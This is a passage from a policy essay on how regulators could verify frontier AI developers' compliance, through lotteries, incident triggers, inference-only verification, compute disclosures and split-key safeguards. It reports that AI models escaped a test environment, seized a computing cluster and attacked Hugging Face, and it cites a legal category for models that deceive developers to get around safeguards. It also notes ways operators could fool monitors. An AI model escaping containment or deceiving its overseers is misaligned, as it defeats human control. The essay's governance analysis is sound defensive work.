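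Inspectors who arrive may still fail to act on a new danger. The skilled inspectors in the earlier example, who act on 58 percent of new dangers, would have about a 30 percent chance of dealing with one within a year, while the weak team, which acts on 9 percent, would have about a 5 percent chance. A lottery is also more likely to catch lasting practices than short ones. A two-month training run has only a 10 percent chance of being inspected while it is under way, so inspectors would also need access to the committed records of earlier runs.

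Random inspections expose many harmless runs to the risk of leaks. In the earlier invented example, an inspection added $120 million of expected harm from leaks, while skilled inspectors avoided $290 million of harm if one run in twenty contained a new danger. If only one in a hundred did, they would avoid $58 million, and a random inspection would do more harm than good. If an outside signal raised the chance to one in five, they would avoid $1.16 billion. A regulator should inspect at random only as often as new dangers justify, and save most of its effort for cases where it has some evidence of one.

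Drawing a developer in a lottery implies no accusation, provided nobody can rig the draw. The regulator could publish its method beforehand and use random numbers from a public source, so anyone could check the result.

A quota also allows inspections without a stated reason. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The inspecting side chose the site without having to explain why. An AI regulator with a similar quota could act on a hunch that it could not have specified in advance as a trigger, and the limit would stop it from harassing a developer indefinitely.

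### Signals from outside

Incidents can reveal dangers that neither the developer nor the regulator was looking for. According to IFP, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 first worked together to break out of an isolated test environment and took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have since reported similar but less elaborate incidents. A compute cap would have given no warning of these incidents. A law that triggered an inspection after any such incident would have let inspectors ask what in the models' training had prepared them to cooperate.

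Lawmakers can define such a trigger loosely, such as any unexpected behaviour by a model that affects systems outside its test environment. This is a standard, in Kaplow's sense, and a panel would have to interpret it case by case. Standards suit triggers better than caps because a developer can't plan around triggers, and a wrong decision about one subjects the developer to an inspection rather than the loss of a finished model.

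A whistle-blower's tip can also trigger fuller disclosure, though a rival or an angry former employee might send a false one. The regulator could first ask a specific question about the developer's committed records, and send inspectors only if the answer supported the tip. That way, a developer could not force its competitors to open their logs simply by accusing them.

To use unexpected capability as a trigger, the regulator has to decide what capability it expects. It might ask for more information whenever a model performs as well as earlier ones that used five times as many operations. This would catch developer B's method even if nobody had anticipated it. If a developer never releases a model, somebody would have to test it inside the company.

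Outside signals tend to arrive late. Hugging Face's systems had been breached before anyone had a reason to investigate. *Trust but Verify* expects such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, and lists how to sort incoming reports as one of the questions California must settle.

### Rules that permit only what they name

An allow-list rule permits only named activities, so anything new fails the check. The cap of 10^26 operations instead permits anything that stays within it, including training methods invented after lawmakers wrote it.

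The clearest example of an allow-list for AI is inference-only verification. Inference means using a finished model to produce answers. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines the approach as establishing that monitored chips are used only for inference from permitted models. This approach could support a verifiable international pause on training.

In one version, each permitted model has a commitment to its weights, and devices hash all the data centre's traffic, as in Cankaya's design and in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). When the verifier later picks a hash, the operator must show that a permitted model produced the recorded output, either by repeating the computation or with a zero-knowledge proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports advances in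 such proofs and suggests they could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

Traffic from a training run would fail this test, because the machines would be exchanging changes to a model's parameters rather than a permitted model's answers. The verifier would not have to recognise the training method, or even know that it was possible.

Small groups of chips with slow outside connections, as described earlier, would add a further barrier while still letting text through. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives groups of 128 chips as an example. The running example's model has 2 × 10^11 parameters, so a full update at one byte per parameter is 200 gigabytes. Over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second, sending it would take more than five hours, and a run of a million steps would take over 600 years. Developers can shorten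 this considerably by compressing updates and sending them less often. A single group could also train a small model alone. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, it could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations a year, roughly a sixtieth of the cap.

The rule also stops legitimate research. A university could not use the monitored chips to train a model that reads medical scans, and safety researchers could not retrain a model to see whether they had removed a dangerous tendency. Lui contrasts inference-only verification with training verification, which checks that training obeys agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Training verification is arguably harder to build but would let some training continue. Lui supports further work on inference-only verification but warns against devoting most technical and political effort to it.

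Lawmakers could also write an allow-list for training. Developers would prove that they had used only approved training programs, and anyone with a new method would have to submit it for review. Developer B's more efficient method passes under the compute cap without the regulator learning anything about it, but it would fail under the allow-list unless B described it to reviewers. B would lose some secrecy, but it would have to disclose only what is new, and only to the reviewers.

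How well this works depends on how the list describes the programs. If it contains exact hashes, a program with even the smallest bug fix no longer matches, and someone has to decide whether it needs a new approval, as with New York's DNA software. If it contains broad categories, such as "training to predict the next token", a dangerous method may fit one of them. A laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments a month and departs from the list in 2 percent of them would file 20 applications a month, and a slow review would delay them all.

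Even a strict allow-list misses new dangers in permitted activities. An approved model could help someone design a weapon, or it could get better at a task by reading its own earlier notes, without any change to its parameters. A dishonest operator could also disguise its activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the real models or data could be encoded in inputs and outputs that look harmless.

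### The burden of false alarms

Any screen for a rare danger has the same problem with false alarms as the classifiers for cloud workloads. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 workloads a month, of which 10 deserve concern, and its program catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

true alarms = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

If every alarm led to an inspection, inspectors would make 109 visits a month and find nothing on 100 of them. They would probably start to treat alarms as routine, and the serious ones could get lost among the rest, much as interest-rate risk did among the examiners' findings at Silicon Valley Bank.

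Several levels of access help because the regulator can follow an alarm with a simpler check before sending inspectors. Suppose it asks for quantities after each alarm, and this second check keeps 90 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the false ones. Inspectors then get about eight real cases and five false ones, so about three in five inspections find something. But the regulator misses about two of the original ten real cases, one at each check. The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both rely on the same measurements, a disguise that gets past one may get past the other.

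A developer could exploit a high rate of false alarms by running many odd but harmless workloads to keep inspectors busy, or by blaming a real violation on a faulty chip. The regulator can discourage this by comparing alarm rates between developers and by fully investigating a random share of the alarms it would otherwise dismiss.

### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains a powerful trigger for fuller disclosure. Any member state that suspects a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, and that state has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, but only if three quarters of its members, or 31 states, vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state must give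 inspectors some access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

Under managed access, the host may protect its secrets by putting away sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and limiting sample analysis to chemicals relevant to the convention. It may also ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is lawful.

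Much of this would work for AI. A developer could redact dataset names in a training log while leaving the number of operations visible, and let inspectors choose 20 of 1,000 files to inspect. If it refused to show one of those files, it could instead prove in zero knowledge, for example, that the file did not describe an undeclared run.

By the mid-2020s, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, despite serious accusations between members. A state that requests one has to make a public accusation, may have to reveal how it got its information, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state may also retaliate with a request of its own. The convention's defenders can reply that the threat of an inspection deters cheating even if no state ever requests one. The lack of requests can't settle the question, because states would make none if deterrence worked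 perfectly or if they were too timid to ask.

The organisation that enforces the convention has carried out thousands of routine inspections of declared sites, which involve no accusation. Under the Additional Protocol, the nuclear agency, rather than a rival state, requests access. An AI agreement could follow these examples by having a neutral body decide on most inspections and choosing some by lottery, so that a visit would not imply guilt.

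### European and Californian powers

The running example's model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but falls below California's threshold of 10^26, so the two sets of powers would apply to it very differently.

Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert". According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then use its investigative powers after informing a board of member states. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission, and *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires at least a simple majority to approve an alert.

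Because "reason to suspect" is a standard, the experts can issue an alert without waiting for a sign that lawmakers listed in advance. But an expert with an unusual worry has to convince at least 30 colleagues first. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 states agree to stop it. The EU's procedure guards well against frivolous alerts but could delay a warning about a danger that most experts have not yet recognised.

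The Commission can also use Article 91 to request the documents and other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. If that information is insufficient, Article 92, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets it evaluate the model itself. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert, so an alert helps but is not required. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through APIs, the interfaces that let other programs use a model, or by further technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

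Testing through an API can reveal abilities that nobody had asked about, but it shows little about how the developer trained the model, which the Commission would have to learn from documents or code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules went beyond the Act's wording by mentioning model weights and hosting infrastructure. The power to conduct evaluations has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to *Article 92*, so there is little experience to judge it by.

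California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within the deadlines described earlier, but it creates no right of inspection. These incidents include injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar incident would probably count only if it involved deception of this kind.

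The duty to report covers only frontier models, so it leaves out the model in the running example and, by Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026. For these models, the law only encourages developers to report. An outdated compute threshold can therefore also exempt developers from making the reports that might have shown lawmakers the problem.

Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives the state some information about unreleased models. The state can fine a developer that fails to report, but SB 53 does not let officials enter a laboratory and read its logs. *Trust but Verify* says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

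### Disclosing how compute is divided

In November 2026, several researchers proposed a level of disclosure between a bare proof and an inspection. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants frontier companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research, customers and other uses. Outside auditors would check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no hidden ones. He argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs these checks, because without them a company could do forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

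Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how this could work:

1. The company logs every workload, including its chip-hours, who started it, and the code, data or model it used. It also keeps transcripts of the models' conversations, except where it has agreed with a customer not to.
2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, and uses AI and human reviewers to separate work that improves its models' capabilities from work that doesn't. It also estimates how much compute stood idle.
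3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error.
4. An auditor verifies the disclosure.

In the proposal's invented example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research and 2 percent on serving customers whose conversations feed back into training. Serving other customers takes 19 percent, safeguards and other research take 4 percent each, and 7 percent is idle. The company could then agree to shift compute away from capabilities. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean consider a cap of 15 percent.

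The hardest step is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will be exact. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and they note that the simplest robust definition would include everything an AI company does. Their approach works like an allow-list, in that all work counts toward the total unless it fits an exempt category. They keep the exemptions so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and for serving the public.

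Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 percent for capabilities could be using 21 percent, two fifths more than the cap allows. That would make a slowdown less effective but would not defeat it.

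The same error would matter much more for the cap of 10^26 operations. A company with 500,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, can carry out about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in two weeks. Six percent of that is about 1.5 × 10^25, slightly less than the entire run declared in the running example. By hiding this much in seven consecutive disclosures, the company could complete a run larger than the cap. Allocation disclosures therefore cannot replace proofs or accounting for individual runs at a company of this size.

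Some of the error comes from compute that appears idle. For example, a company could report busy chips as idle unless the hardware showed otherwise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that its guarantee processors could confirm that a chip was idle or offline.

Dean and Larsen also propose publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company classifies as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a mislabelled project uses 5 percent of the compute in this category, the chance that the sample includes it is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79 percent. For a project that uses 0.5 percent, the chance is 14 percent.

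The disclosures leave an important gap in what a regulator can discover. A sudden rise in the compute that a company's own models use internally might prompt a regulator to ask what they were doing. But if developer B found a method ten times as efficient and used the same share of its compute for research as before, its disclosure would look unchanged. The sampled projects would not reveal the method, because they come only from work that the company says is unrelated to capabilities. The auditors might notice it, since they would have to examine the capabilities work to check how the company had classified it. A law could let them report the method to the regulator in confidence.

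Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect executives who face liability to check their own companies more carefully. They also admit that executives could lie, that staff could conspire without the executives knowing, and that a company could gradually adopt favourable classifications without anyone intending to deceive. They published the proposal quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

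### Safeguards against misuse

A power to open a company's records will attract officials who want to use it for other purposes. IFP requires that any policy in this area avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse. The danger increases with each level of disclosure, since an official can learn one fact by abusing a proof but can take the weights by abusing full access.

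One protection is to encrypt the records and divide the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key is a number S, and any two of several people should be able to recover it together. The developer picks a random number r and draws the line:

y = S + r × x

Each person receives one point on the line, other than the point where x is 0. Two points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is S. Someone with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line can be drawn from that point to any possible key at x = 0. To require three people to cooperate, the developer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems do the same arithmetic in a finite range of whole numbers.

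Suppose the key to the records is split into five shares, any three of which can open them, and the developer, the regulator, a court, an independent auditor and a legislative officer hold one each. If each holder has an independent 5 percent chance of joining an abuse, the chance that at least three do so is 0.12 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to a proper request, at least three agree 99 percent of the time. Both figures assume that the holders act independently, and an authoritarian government that controlled three of them could open the records whenever it liked. Splitting the key also doesn't limit what inspectors remember after they see the records. The developer would also have to prove that the encrypted files match its earlier commitments, since it could otherwise encrypt random numbers.

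A log of requests makes abuse easier to detect. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) is about governments that keep secret records and whose agencies may even follow secret rules. It combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs so that the public can check that the records obey the rules without seeing either, and nobody can back-date an entry. An AI regulator could use such a log to prove that a judge had approved every inspection before it began, without naming the developers.

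The log has the same weakness as a developer's compliance proof, because both show only what somebody decided in advance to check. A regulator that sent inspectors to one company ten times, each time with valid approval, would pass a check that every visit was approved. The public would notice the pattern only if the log also had to show how the visits were distributed.

Judges can consider whether a request is reasonable, as they do when an American agency seeks a warrant to inspect a business, but they need to hear both sides. The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it refused about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications. The refusal rate overstates the court's leniency, because the court also required changes to applications. Its presiding judge reported in 2013 that over three months it had required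 substantial changes to about a quarter of them. In 2015 Congress let the court appoint outside advocates to argue against the government in important cases.

An AI regulator would rarely need secret hearings. Police often seek warrants in secret because a warning would let a suspect destroy or alter evidence. A developer that has committed to its training records can still delete them, but it cannot replace them with false ones undetected, and a law could treat missing records as a violation. So the developer could usually appear before the judge, explain which files contain its most valuable methods, and propose another way to answer the regulator's question.
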